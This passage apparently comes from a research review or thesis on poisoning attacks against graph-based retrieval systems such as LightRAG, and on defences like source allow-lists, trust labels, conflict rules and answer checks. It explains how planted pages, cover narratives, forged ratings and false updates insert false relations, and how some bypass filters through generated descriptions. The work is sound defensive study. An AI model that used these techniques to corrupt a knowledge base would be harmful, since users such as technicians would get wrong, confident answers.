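The clustering stage has further problems in a graph. Entity descriptions, relations, summaries and original passages differ in length and style, so sorting them into two clusters might separate kinds of item rather than true items from false ones. A description of the pump that combines one false page with ten genuine ones will probably resemble genuine descriptions. If the filter removes it anyway, the model also loses the true facts in it. Removing only the planted passage leaves the false relation in the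 graph.

Filtering the documents before the software builds the graph would avoid the problem of mixed items. *SeCon-RAG* (2025), a later defence for ordinary RAG, includes a step that could do this. The step clusters the whole collection and discards documents too close to the centre of their cluster, on the assumption that poisoned texts written for the same question have similar wording.

GragPoison's eight texts about one false relation might form such a cluster, because they all name the same pump and seal. A KEPo attack on one question needs only one text, so there is no cluster to find. Genuine manuals can also repeat standard phrases on hundreds of pages, so a filter strict enough to remove the eight false texts might remove many of those pages too.

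## Defences that weigh sources and check relations

An operator can also judge a claim by its source, whether or not its wording looks suspicious. Liang and colleagues tried this on the MuSiQue collection by adding a sentence to each text that rated its trustworthiness. Clean texts got 5 out of 5 and questionable ones got 3. GragPoison's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%, a much larger drop than they achieved by rephrasing questions, letting the model use its own knowledge or comparing several answers.

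### What the trust labels assumed

Liang and colleagues had planted the false texts themselves, so they knew which ones to mark down. An operator wouldn't know which texts were false and would have to rate whole sources, for example by giving the company's manuals a 5 and the maintenance forum a 3. Genuine forum posts would then get the same low rating as the planted ones, and a false page from a supplier's hacked account would get a 5.

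A rough estimate shows how much such mistakes might matter. Suppose the attacker gets the texts for a fifth of the false relations into highly rated sources, and the attack works on those as often as it did without labels. The success rate would then be

$$0.8 \times 45.7\% + 0.2 \times 89.2\% \approx 54.4\%$$

The real figure could be higher, because a model might rely more on a false text rated 5 than on the same text unrated.

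Even with the labels in the right places, the attack worked on almost half of the questions. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* attributes this to the system, which still retrieves the labelled text and can still treat it as true. The cover narrative probably contributes too, because the model can rate the manual as more reliable and still answer as if the seal has changed since the manual came out.

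The extracting model may also have left some of the labels out of its descriptions during indexing. Liang and colleagues don't report how often the labels survived, so it isn't clear whether the labels worked through the graph or only through the original chunks. They also tested only one dataset and one pair of ratings, and don't report how the labels affected accuracy without an attack. A rating of 1 for questionable texts might have stopped more attacks, but it might also have led the system to ignore honest posts.

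A rating inside the text is easy to forge, because an attacker who knows about the scheme can include a high rating in the planted page. The software should keep ratings in a separate field that contributors can't edit.

### Carrying trust through the graph

Liang and colleagues write that a complete version would require re-engineering Microsoft GraphRAG. During extraction, the software would have to attach the source's rating to every entity, relation and summary, so it would need a record of each chunk's source.

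Merging makes it difficult to weigh sources. Suppose the Arden pump appears in ten manual chunks rated 5 and one forum chunk rated 3. If the software averages the ratings, the pump's merged description gets 4.8, and the forum's false claim about the seal shares that rating. If it uses the lowest rating, the whole description gets a 3, so anyone could discredit the manual's facts about a pump by posting about it.

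Knowledge-graph software would do better to store each claim separately, along with its source. LightRAG merges claims into combined descriptions, and Yingyan He found that false claims could reach the model through these descriptions even when a source filter had removed the planted chunks.

Agents' memories have a similar problem. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways in which untrusted content can come to look trusted:

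- The agent summarises the content, and the summary no longer shows where it came from.
- A trusted tool repeats the content, so it now seems to come from the tool.
- The attacker supplies several texts that appear to confirm one another.

In a graph, merging descriptions and writing community summaries could have the first effect, and GragPoison's differently worded copies could have the third. Louck proposes tying an item's authority to its origin, so that rewriting or repeating the item can't raise that authority.

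Trust ratings could also affect retrieval. In the earlier example with supporting relations, the false relation between the Arden pump and seal type C scored 18 and took the fourth of five places. If the software multiplied each score by the source's rating divided by 5, the false relation would score 10.8, fall behind the pump's relations to the housing (17) and the control unit (15), and drop off the list. But if local search selected seal type C, both ends of the false relation would be in the selection, and it would still rank ahead of those two unless the rating also affected the rule that puts such relations first.

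Checking only the ratings of retrieved items would miss some manipulation. Yingyan He cites *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) for the point that an untrusted change to a graph's structure can alter which records the software selects. For example, an attacker could add low-rated links that push a genuine but unhelpful relation up the list and a useful one off it. Every relation the model received would still have a good rating. Counting only links from trusted sources when calculating degree would prevent this, but it would also lower the rank of facts that only the forum covers well.

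Liang and colleagues propose a final step of telling the answering model to prefer highly rated material and to express uncertainty when equally trusted sources disagree. A technician might then learn that two documents name different seals. This is more useful than a confident wrong answer, but it doesn't tell them which tool to use.

Commercial platforms provide only part of the necessary record. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, and found that their retrieval products can return or cite sources. None offered cryptographic provenance for the collection, which could reveal whether someone had altered a document after its source issued it. Such provenance would help against attackers who edit existing pages, as Wen and colleagues' attackers do, but not against those who publish new false pages, which can also carry valid signatures.

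### Recognising that two relations conflict

The software can apply a rule to resolve a conflict instead of leaving it to the answering model. It can do this when it writes a relation into the graph or when it reads relations to answer a question. It first has to detect the conflict. A pump has many bolts but might have only one shaft seal, so two "uses" relations may or may not contradict each other.

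*TOKI* (2026), a design for agents' memories, gives an exact condition. Each fact has a subject s, a predicate p (the kind of link), an object o and a period V during which the fact holds in the world. Two facts contradict each other if

$$s_1 = s_2,\quad p_1 = p_2,\quad o_1 \neq o_2,\quad V_1 \cap V_2 \neq \varnothing$$

The software can detect a contradiction between two facts only if the periods they cover overlap. If the manual lists seal type A from 2023 with no end date, and a false page lists seal type B from this spring, the periods overlap and the software can flag the pair. But if the false page also states that seal type A went out of use this spring, and the software accepts that end date, the periods no longer overlap and it finds no contradiction. The software should therefore accept an end date only from a source at least as reliable as the one behind the original fact.

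Manuals often give no dates for their facts. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a graph-based RAG engine built on PostgreSQL, treats a relation without dates as always valid. The manual's undated statement about the seal would then overlap in time with any later claim, which makes the conflict easier to find. If someone has declared that kind of relation exclusive, the engine resolves the conflict by letting the later document override the earlier one.

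### Why neither the newest nor the oldest claim should always win

A newest-wins rule can help an attacker even when it works as intended. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a memory that several agents share. In all 90 cases where the memory admitted two contradictory entries, the newer one replaced the older one within about six seconds. The test did not check whether the newer entry was true, and a false seal type added by an attacker would presumably replace the correct one just as reliably.

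Such a rule could also make GragPoison's cover narrative unnecessary, because the rule marks the true relation as outdated before the answering model sees it. The tests in *MoM* (2026), another design for agents' memories, also assume that the last entry overrides earlier ones. *MoM* leaves backdated reports and sources of different authority to future work, although these are the cases an operator would most need to handle when someone plants a false update.

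Preferring the oldest claim would stop a false page from displacing the manual, but it would also block a genuine service bulletin. If the attacker posted about a new pump before the manufacturer published its manual, the rule would favour the false claim over the true one.

The table compares these rules with one that prefers the more trusted source and uses the date only to break ties. It assumes that the older manual gives seal type A and was correct at the time. It also assumes that the manual and the manufacturer's bulletins have equal trust ratings and that the forum has a lower one.

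| New claim that the pump uses seal type B | Newest wins | Oldest wins | More trusted source wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| False forum post | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Genuine bulletin from the manufacturer | Right | Wrong | Right |
| False bulletin from the manufacturer's hacked account | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Genuine change, so far reported only on the forum | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The mixed rule handles the first two cases, which are probably the most common. For the other two, someone has to check with the manufacturer, because the documents don't contain enough information to settle them.

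*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the replacement of a claim over time from the correction of an error and from two claims that hold in different contexts, and warns against handling all three with a newest-wins rule. Two claims about the pump's seal may conflict because the manufacturer changed the seal, because the manual contains a misprint, or because the pump takes one seal for cold water and another for hot. A careful system would handle these cases differently, but an attacker can imitate any of them.

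A language model asked to resolve a conflict between relations can still choose the false one. While building the graph, *MemGraphRAG* (2026) gives a model the conflicting relations and their source passages. The model keeps the relation it considers correct, and if both seem equally valid, it prefers the one with the more specific or credible source. A false page that gives a date and a reason for the change may be more specific than a single line in a manual. For facts that depend on time, the model adds the period to each relation. The graph might then record that the pump used seal type A until this spring and has used type B since, so the attacker's false claim would be stored as current.

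*EvoTrustRAG* (2026) sorts each conflict between two retrieved facts into one of four outcomes: a supported change over time, signs of manipulation behind the first fact, signs of manipulation behind the second, or no clear explanation. It builds a graph of the evidence for each fact and the order of events, then adjusts its decisions about pairs of facts so that they are consistent with one another. For example, seal type A can't have given way to B, B to C, and C to A in a single sequence of replacements.

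Being able to leave a conflict unresolved is useful because a false update may look as well supported as a real one. However, the method relies only on the retrieved context, and an attacker may have written part of it.

### Using authority and confidence as well as dates

*Write-Time Conflict Governance for Trustworthy Dynamic RAG* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a protocol that uses a claim's confidence as well as its date. According to Yingyan He, the protocol decides between conflicting relations before they enter the graph.

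Whether a confidence score helps depends on what it measures. If it measures the extracting model's estimated probability that a page links the Arden pump to seal type B, a clearly written false page will score highly. If it measures how many texts state the link, the attacker can plant three paraphrases. A score based on the source's record is harder to manipulate, but the operator needs the same reliable source ratings as a trust-label system.

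Wang, Zhang and colleagues' *LedgerRAG* (2026) collects evidence while answering a question. According to Yingyan He, it keeps a ledger of the evidence for each claim, recording when the claim is valid, how authoritative its source is and any conflicts. The system uses the ledger to decide whether to retrieve more evidence, refresh what it has or stop.

For the pump, such a ledger might list seal type A with the manual as its source and seal type B with the forum post as its source, and mark the two as conflicting. The system could then look for the manufacturer's latest bulletin before recommending a tool. This would help if the collection contains a bulletin, but if it contains only the manual and eight texts from GragPoison, another search may find more of the attacker's evidence.

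A system can also apply such a rule when it answers a question. *ConflictRAG* (2026) bases the answer on the most credible sources and adds a note that describes the conflict, lists the sources and states its confidence. Both claims remain available, so a bad decision about one question doesn't delete the true relation from the graph.

A read-time check can only compare claims that the software has retrieved, though. It would find no conflict in the earlier example where planted relations filled all five places on the list. To find one, the software would have to search for other seals linked to the pump before accepting the one it received.

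*ConflictRAG* also proposes a combined score that gives correct answers a weight of 35%, detecting conflicts and resolving them appropriately 25% each, and faithfulness to the sources 15%. The paper presents the score as diagnostic and acknowledges that it favours systems with a separate component for handling conflicts. A high combined score therefore isn't enough to show that a system gives fewer wrong answers under attack.

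Write-time rules, by contrast, can compare a new relation with everything in the graph, but a mistake affects every later question. *TOKI* limits the damage by moving the losing fact in a conflict to an audit record, so an operator can recover it.

*TOKI* and *WorldDB* (2026), a memory engine that checks relations before storing them, also record the date each fact became true and the date the system learned it. An attacker can claim that the seal changed in March, but can't normally change the record that the page arrived on 10 April. If the operator later discovers that someone hacked the forum on 9 April, the arrival dates help identify the facts to review.

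### Checking each step of a question

*Defense against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) presents HoG-GRAG, which checks the relations used to answer a question instead of comparing only the final answers. According to Yingyan He, it splits a multi-hop question into ordered steps, monitors each step for inconsistencies that poisoning might cause, and removes the affected entities and relations.

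To find the tool for the Arden pump's seal, the software would first look up which seal the pump uses, then which tool removes that seal. If it retrieved both seal type A and seal type B in the first step, the conflict would be visible before the search moved on to the threaded extractor. Checking only the second step would reveal no error, because the threaded extractor does remove seal type B.

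The software still has to decide which seal relation to remove. If it removes the true one, the false one stays in the graph. If it removes seal type B entirely instead of only the false relation to it, questions about the pump that really uses that seal may also fail. Removing only the relation is safer when the false entity also has genuine facts attached.

After removing the false relation, the software needs enough true evidence to complete the chain. If the false relation had pushed the true one off the list, the software would have to search again. If an attacker had edited the manual's only statement about the seal, the graph would contain no true alternative and perhaps no inconsistency to detect.

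Mistakes can also accumulate over a long chain. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of removing a relation that the answer needs, independently of the other checks. The checks would then remove at least one needed relation for 9.75% of two-hop questions and about 14% of three-hop questions. Each step may also require its own retrieval and language model call.

The hardest test for such a method is an attacker who knows that it checks each step. The attacker could plant facts that agree with the false seal at every later step, as GragPoison already does to make the system recommend a particular tool. The false seal would still conflict with the true one, but the attacker could supply a convincing explanation for the conflict.

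### Training a model on corrupted graphs

*DMI-RAG* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested its defence against attackers who knew about it, but in a very different setting from GragPoison's. The attacker could edit the graph directly and corrupt 10%, 20% or 30% of its edges, split equally between adding false relations, deleting true ones and changing relation types. The graph came from Wikidata, and the answering model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

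The defence trains the answering model instead of filtering its input. One part of the training teaches it to prefer responses based on the clean graph over those based on a corrupted one. The other teaches it to treat a slightly altered but still correct graph as similar to the original, and a corrupted graph as different. A separate model generates harder corruptions as the answering model improves.

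Fei and colleagues measured the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one. They summarised the damage as a robustness drop, the fraction of correct answers lost under attack:

$$\text{drop} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on the corrupted graph}}{\text{accuracy on the clean graph}}$$

The table shows some of the results on HotpotQA with 30% of the edges corrupted. ATM is an earlier method that also trains the model on adversarial examples.

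| Method | Clean graph | Corrupted graph | Robustness drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.2% | 19.5% | 49.0% |
| RobustRAG | 41.7% | 28.9% | 30.7% |
| ATM | 43.1% | 30.2% | 29.9% |
| DMI-RAG | 46.2% | 39.8% | 13.9% |

The trained model did better than the others even without an attack. With 10% of the edges corrupted, its performance dropped by 4.2%, compared with 12.3% for ATM. Training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 A100 graphics processors, or roughly 620 to 830 processor-hours. Answers took 38% longer, an increase Fei and colleagues call negligible.

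Fei and colleagues also gave attackers full knowledge of the defence and tested three strategies. In one, the attacker aimed the corruptions at the part of the training that deals with meaning, and the system still detected them 100% of the time. They explain that changes which evade one part of the defence become easier for the other to detect. However, they report no false-alarm rate, and a detector that flags every graph would also catch every attack. They also don't report answer accuracy under these attacks, so it isn't clear how much knowing the defence helped the attackers.

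These results may not carry over to a planted seal relation. A model trained to handle many corrupted edges could still accept one false relation that has supporting links and a plausible reason for contradicting the manual. The model may also have already learned many of the facts in Wikidata, whereas the Arden pump's seal would be new to it. An operator would need to test the trained model with planted documents, because directly corrupting edges skips the extraction and merging stages.

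### Keeping a separate graph for verification

An agent's memory can receive new claims in every conversation, and Luo and colleagues showed that one message can poison it. In *A Graph-Collaborative Defence against Knowledge-Base Poisoning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a second graph to detect poisoned memories. According to Yingyan He, this graph is outside the retrieval system that supplies the agent's answers.

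Checking the memory against a separate graph can help because poisoning the memory doesn't automatically poison that graph. If a message from a technician listed seal type B for the Arden pump, the software could compare this with a verification graph built from the manufacturer's manuals and hold back the new relation until someone confirmed the change.

This works only if the two graphs use different sources. If the software builds both from the same messages, the false seal may appear in both. If the verification graph contains only an old manual, it will flag every genuine change of seal until someone updates it. The operator still needs a reliable way to admit updates, but only for the smaller set of documents used to build the verification graph.

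### Starting with the relations that most questions use

Shared relations may also help the defender. This is an inference from how the attack works, and none of these studies tested it. If one false relation spoils several answers, removing it can repair them all, so an operator with limited time could start by checking the relations that the most questions depend on.

However, defending is harder than attacking, because an attacker needs to falsify only one relation in each question's chain, while a defender has to check all of them to be sure of the answer. The table applies this to the original six questions about the Arden and Corley pumps, with the defender checking the most widely used relations first.

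| Relation checked next | Questions that depend on it | Questions with all relations checked so far |
|---|---|---|
| Arden pump uses seal type A | 4 | 0 |
| Hook tool removes seal type A | 4 | 1 |
| Corley pump uses seal type A | 2 | 2 |
| Dunmore supplies the hook tool | 2 | 4 |
| Seal type A lasts 2,000 operating hours | 1 | 5 |
| Silicone grease suits seal type A | 1 | 6 |

The attacker could affect all six questions with two false relations, but the defender needs six checks to verify every chain. Sharing relations still saves the defender work, because checking each question separately would repeat some relations and take 14 checks.

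Relations should be prioritised for checking by how likely they are to be false and how serious an error would be, as well as by how many questions depend on them. Suppose 40 questions a month depend on a relation from the manual with a 0.1% chance of being false, and 10 depend on a forum claim with a 5% chance. The expected numbers of affected questions are 0.04 and 0.5, so the forum claim should be checked first. A relation about a seal that holds back hot water should also take priority over one about the colour of a pump's housing.

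An operator can estimate these numbers from a log of the questions people ask, which the attacker normally doesn't have. But after a successful attack, the log may show questions using the false seal relation instead of the true one. Counting the two relations separately could make both look less important than they are. The operator should group relations by the question they are meant to answer, such as which seal the Arden pump uses, and compare all the competing answers.

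Deleting the false edge may not be enough to repair the answers. The pump's description and a community summary may still contain the claim, and a supporting relation may still recommend the attacker's tool. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* makes the related point that provenance links can help someone correct errors in derived material but don't guarantee correction. The operator would have to remove the planted texts, rebuild what the model wrote from them and ask all the dependent questions again. Having a second person approve the deletion would also be worthwhile, because removing the true seal relation by mistake could spoil the same four answers.

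## Three defences tested in every combination

An operator can run several defences together so that one might stop what another misses. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tests this on LightRAG with a filter that weighs sources, a check on relations in the graph and a check on the final answer. Yingyan He ran the three defences separately, in pairs and all together against the adapted shared-relation attack, which plants rival claims about where a building rule applies.

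### How the three defences work

The source filter acts on retrieved text. LightRAG finds more chunks than the 20 it passes to the answering model, so the filter scores each chunk c for the question q and keeps the highest-scoring ones:

$$S(c) = \alpha\,S_{\text{similarity}}(c,q) + \beta\,S_{\text{trust}}(c) - \gamma\,S_{\text{oddity}}(c)$$

The weights α, β and γ stayed fixed throughout. Similarity is LightRAG's own measure of how well the chunk matches the question. Trust depends on a list of approved files, which also records each file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A chunk from an approved, unaltered file scores 2 for trust, and one from an unlisted file scores −1. If the pump company listed only its own manuals, a forum post about seal type B would score three points lower on trust than any page of the manual.

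The oddity score has two parts. The first penalises chunks that rank near the top by text similarity but are missing from the graph's ranking, or the reverse. The second penalises chunks that match the question unusually well and also have an unusual length or style.

The graph check compares numerical relations with a table of 145 official values. Each row gives a subject, a kind of relation, a comparison, a number and a unit, such as "seal on the Arden pump, replacement interval, at most, 2,000, hours". If a retrieved relation gives 3,000 hours, the software removes the relation from the model's input, but not the text it came from.

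The answer check uses natural language inference, in which a model judges whether one text supports another. A small model, mDeBERTa, compares each sentence of the answer with the evidence it cites. The evidence may support the sentence, contradict it, do neither, or do both in different places. The system gives the answer only if the evidence supports every sentence and contradicts none of them. Otherwise, it advises the user to consult the original document.

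### Why test all eight combinations

Three defences that can each be on or off give 2³ = 8 combinations, including the one with no defence. Testing no defence and then each defence alone would take only four runs, but it would not show whether one defence still helps when another is on. For example, the source filter might remove all the text that the answer check would have caught, or the answer check might block answers that the filter had already repaired.

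Yingyan He used an index in which the attack targeted 72 questions and did not target the other 78. The system answered all 150 questions three times under each combination of defences, giving 3,600 answers. He judged the attack's success by the same strict rule as in the undefended tests, so a refusal never counted as a success.

The criterion for a successful defence, set before any attack run, was

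$$\text{ASR}_{\text{defended}} \leq \min\left(0.5 \times \text{ASR}_{\text{undefended}},\ 0.10\right)$$

The attack success rate without a defence was 15.7%, so the threshold was 7.9%.

| Defences on | Attack success rate | Targeted questions refused | Untargeted questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0.0% | 89.7% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0.0% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0.0% | 87.2% |
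| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 15.4% |
| Source filter and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 91.0% |
| Source filter and answer check | 0.0% | 76.9% | 32.1% |
| Graph check and answer check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0.0% | 79.6% | 23.1% |

The 23.1% in the last row is a calculation from the reported effects of the graph check.

Six of the seven defended combinations met the threshold. Using all three defences together gave the lowest attack success rate, zero, but that system refused four-fifths of the targeted questions and correctly answered fewer than a quarter of the untargeted ones. With the source filter alone, a few attacks succeeded, but the system refused no targeted questions and answered the untargeted ones about as accurately as before.

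A system that refused every question would also have an attack success rate of zero. The refusal rate shows whether a defence is working this way, and accuracy on untargeted questions shows how much it worsens answers for ordinary users. The attack success rate is still needed, because the undefended system refused no targeted questions and did well on untargeted ones.

Yingyan He repeated the experiment twice, first after correcting errors in the answer check and then after correcting errors in the graph check. With the source filter alone, the system answered between 84% and 86% of targeted questions correctly in all three runs. With the answer check alone, that share fell from 4.6% to 0.5% after the check was corrected.

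### What the answer check stopped

The attack success rate can be split into two factors:

$$\text{ASR} = (1-r)\,s$$

r is the share of targeted questions the system refuses, and s is the attack's success rate among the answers it gives. With the answer check alone, 60 of the 216 answers got through. The attack succeeded in 10 of those 60, so s was 16.7%, compared with 15.7% without a defence. The check lowered the overall attack success rate by blocking most answers, but those it let through were about as likely to be successful attacks as answers given without a defence.

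Only 10 of the 60 answers (16.7%) were fully correct, compared with 42.1% of all answers without a defence. The reported totals imply that the system refused about 79% of the untargeted questions, a higher share than for the targeted ones.

In the first run, the check never found a contradiction. It blocked answers only because it could not confirm them. One reason is that LightRAG's references point to files rather than to the passages the model used, so the check compared each sentence with many unrelated chunks.

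This probably made genuine answers especially hard to confirm. The two genuine volumes averaged 425 chunks each, while each planted passage was a separate short file. A reference to a planted file therefore led to text that supported the false claim, but a reference to a genuine volume led to hundreds of chunks on other subjects. A system that cited exact passages might refuse far fewer questions.

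More precise references would not solve the other problem, which is that the check tests whether the cited text supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. If a forum page falsely states that the Arden pump uses seal type B, an answer that repeats the claim and cites the page is well supported. Without the source filter, 110 of the 115 wrong answers that passed the check cited a planted passage. The model was also more confident about those answers than about the correct ones, with average scores of 0.74 and 0.64.

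### How the defences affect one another

Two defences interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is on. The next table shows how much the source filter raised accuracy on targeted questions in each setting, counting refusals as wrong. The gains were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Other defences on | Accuracy without the source filter | Accuracy with it | Gain in percentage points |
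|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1% | 85.6% | 43.5 |
| Graph check | 44.9% | 84.3% | 39.4 |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 19.4% | 14.8 |
| Graph check and answer check | 6.9% | 16.7% | 9.7 |

If A is accuracy, F the source filter and C the answer check, the interaction between them is

$$\Delta = \big[A(F,C) - A(C)\big] - \big[A(F) - A(\varnothing)\big]$$

where ∅ means no defence. The accuracies in the table give

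$$\Delta = (19.4 - 4.6) - (85.6 - 42.1) = 14.8 - 43.5 = -28.7$$

If the two defences did not interact, their effects would add. The filter alone raised accuracy by 43.5 points and the answer check alone lowered it by 37.5, so together they should have given 42.1 + 43.5 − 37.5 = 48.1%. Actual accuracy was 19.4%, 28.7 points lower.

Yingyan He explains that the filter removes the planted passages before the answer check can reject them, and the check then withholds answers that would have been correct. The refusals alone account for most of the interaction. Refusing 76.9% of questions at random would shrink a gain of 43.5 points to about 10. Measured as a ratio, the interaction reverses, because the filter doubled accuracy without the answer check and quadrupled it with the check.

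The thesis concludes that nobody can state a single contribution for each defence. This is right about the size of the effects, but their direction is much clearer. In all four settings, the source filter raised accuracy and the answer check lowered it.

The graph check changed accuracy by less than 3 points in either direction. Accuracy without a defence varied from 38.9% to 47.2% between repeats of the same test, so differences this small could easily be chance. The check could use the official table to rule on only 67 of the 150 questions, and the attack did not need to contradict a number in the table. For example, an attacker could leave the pump's 2,000-hour interval unchanged and claim that it applies only to cold water. The planted text also still reached the model, because the check removes only relations.

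A longer table would cover more questions, but someone would have to copy every official value by hand. When the table holds the value a user asks for, the system might as well answer from it.

*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) also tested defences separately and together, but it tested two defences and used conventional RAG. One is a retriever trained on examples of poisoned text. The other is a filter that removes each retrieved document in turn and flags those whose removal changes the answer. According to Yingyan He, some attacks still succeeded with the retriever alone, but none did with the filter alone or with both. Since the filter alone had stopped every attack, testing them together could not show whether the retriever added anything.

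The attack in that test was also easy to avoid, since even with no defence it had almost no effect on BM25, a standard keyword search. Kumar and colleagues call a test against attacks such as PoisonedRAG the most important next step.

### What the source filter costs

Yingyan He ran the filter on the unpoisoned index to measure its effect on accuracy without an attacker. Accuracy did not change. The plan allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points, and the 95% lower bound was a loss of 4.64, so the filter passed by 0.36 points, or about half a question out of 150.

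In that version, the oddity score took its graph ranking from LightRAG's local search, which starts from entities. A variant that used global search, which starts from relations and themes, lost 32.0 points of accuracy. The oddity score must have caused this loss, not the list of approved files, because every chunk in the unpoisoned index came from an approved file and had the same trust score. Presumably, many useful chunks ranked high in one search and were missing from the other.

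Nearly all of the filter's protection seems to come from the list. In one defended run, LightRAG found about 55 planted chunks for each targeted question, but none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from the 360 planted files. The software didn't have to recognise any false claim, because the planted files weren't on the list. An operator might do as well with the list alone and avoid the risk of the oddity score, but the thesis includes no test of that version.

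### False claims that bypass all three defences

The attack still succeeded in 5 of 216 answers with the source filter on, although none of the 5 cited a planted passage. The same thing happened in 9 answers in one repeat of the experiment. Ordinary mistakes probably don't explain these answers, because no answer from the unpoisoned index met the strict rule.

Yingyan He took two questions where this happened and recorded everything the model received, three times for each question. All six times, the false claim was in the entity or relation descriptions and never in the text chunks.

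LightRAG writes these descriptions when it builds the graph, so a false claim from a forum page can enter the Arden pump's description before the source filter blocks the page. The graph check covers only numerical relations that match a row of the official table, and the answer check uses only the evidence that the answer cites. A claim in the pump's description can therefore get past all three defences.

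Yingyan He writes that the descriptions carry no document provenance. LightRAG does keep some record of sources, since the developers' guide from Guo and colleagues describes limits on how many chunks and files it can associate with an entity or relation. But that record covers each description as a whole. It can show that the manual and a forum page both contributed to the pump's description, but not which one supplied the sentence about seal type B. Once an entry reaches its file limit, the software also stops adding new file names to the store it searches, so the forum page may not appear there.

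### A genuine amendment that was not on the list

A filter based on a list can't tell a false page from a genuine document that nobody has approved yet. To measure how much this matters, Yingyan He added a real 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered each question three times with the source filter on.

| Amendment | Questions answered correctly |
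|---|---|
| Not in the collection | 3 of 20 |
| In the collection but not on the list | 17 of 20 |
| In the collection and on the list | 16 of 20 |

The system did just as well when the amendment was unlisted, even though the filter blocked its text. For 16 of the 20 questions, the amendment had wording that appeared nowhere else in the collection. On 14 of those 16, that wording reached the model through entity or relation descriptions, and it did not arrive as a text chunk in any of the 48 recorded inputs.

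With only 20 questions, the test could have missed a moderate loss. If the filter spoiled one such question in ten, the test would still have about a 12% chance of showing no loss. The recordings are stronger evidence than the scores because they show how the information got past the filter.

A false amendment should be able to take the same route. Yingyan He tested the fabricated amendment notices only without a defence, and LightRAG repeated them in every answer. The source filter would probably block their text, but LightRAG would already have written their claims into the graph. The shared-relation attack rarely succeeded through descriptions alone. False amendments might do better because they explain why the genuine text in the model's context gives a different value.

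An operator could close this route by checking the list before LightRAG builds the graph. The model would then extract nothing from an unlisted file, whether its content was true or false. Until someone approved a genuine amendment, the system would have to answer without it, and the first row of the table shows that only 3 of the 20 answers were correct in that case. The filter avoided this loss of accuracy in the test because it failed to keep the amendment out.

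### An attacker who knew the defences

Attackers can adapt once they know how a defence works. Yingyan He first stated which files and table fields the attacker could see, then wrote three new versions of the attack, each aimed at one of the defences.

- Against the source filter, the attacker rewrote the passages to improve their similarity and oddity scores.
- Against the graph check, the attacker moved the false value to a related quantity that the official table did not cover. This was possible for only 32 of the 72 questions.
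- Against the answer check, the attacker placed each false conclusion next to a sentence that supported it.

Even without a defence, none of the three versions did better than the original attack. Their success rates were 12.0%, 0.5% and 8.8%, compared with 15.7% for the original, counting questions that a version could not attack as failures. Against all three defences together, neither the original attack nor any of the versions succeeded in at least two of three attempts on any question.

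The statistical test counts the questions on which only one of the two attacks succeeds. If the new version wins on c questions and the original on none, a result this one-sided would occur by chance with probability

$$p = 0.5^{c}$$

This is 6.3% for four questions and 3.1% for five. The new version therefore had to gain at least five of the 72 questions, or 6.9 percentage points, to pass the usual 5% threshold.

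The full defence left the test even less to measure, because the source filter removed every planted chunk. The attacker could reword the passages but not change whether their files were on the list. Beating the filter would require getting a page onto the list, perhaps through a supplier's hacked account, or writing text that causes harm through the descriptions. None of the three versions used either method.

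Yingyan He later repeated the test with only the answer check on. The version of the attack aimed at that check got 17 of 213 answers past it, compared with 5 for the original attack. The version aimed at the source filter, which was off, got 18 through, so the increase may not come from targeting the check. Neither the increase in answers nor the number of successful attacks was statistically significant. The check blocked about 98% of answers under the original attack, so even a much better attacker could hardly have shown a measurable advantage.

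The attacker also had only one attempt at each passage. In the original design, the attacker's model would receive the answer check's result and revise the text, but Yingyan He never connected that feedback. An attacker who could retry after each failure might do considerably better.

A layered defence for conventional RAG did badly when an attacker got past its first layer. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combined a screen for incoming documents, a re-ranking of retrieved documents by trust and a vote among three language models. It reduced the success rate of the standard PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. The attacker then reformatted the documents without changing their false claims, and all 500 passed the screen. The reformatted attack succeeded 62% of the time with the full defence and 56% without it.

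The other two layers both failed because they relied on the same retrieved text. Three models that read the same false passages can easily give the same wrong answer, and their agreement reached 0.96 out of 1 while the attack succeeded nearly every time. Mohanty and colleagues therefore showed how the later layers perform after the first has failed. Yingyan He's attacker never defeated the source filter, so it is still unknown how well the later layers would protect LightRAG if the filter failed.

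### How far the results apply

One person wrote the questions, built the attacks and defences, and analysed the answers. An independent language model's scoring matched the original on 50 of 58 answers, but those answers came from only 30 of the 150 questions, all of which required explanations rather than numbers.

All the tests used one version of LightRAG, one answering model and one collection of two official volumes. Listing the approved files was easy because the government had published both volumes. A company whose collection includes supplier bulletins, technicians' notes and a public forum would have to decide which of thousands of files to approve, and some unapproved files would contain facts its technicians need.

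Yingyan He tested the defence combinations against only the shared-relation attack. A planned test against passages written for single questions, which had succeeded more often without a defence, never took place. The source filter should block those passages too, since they would also come from unlisted files. However, those passages had added even more wholly planted relations to the graph than the shared-relation attack did, so more of their false claims might reach the model through the descriptions.
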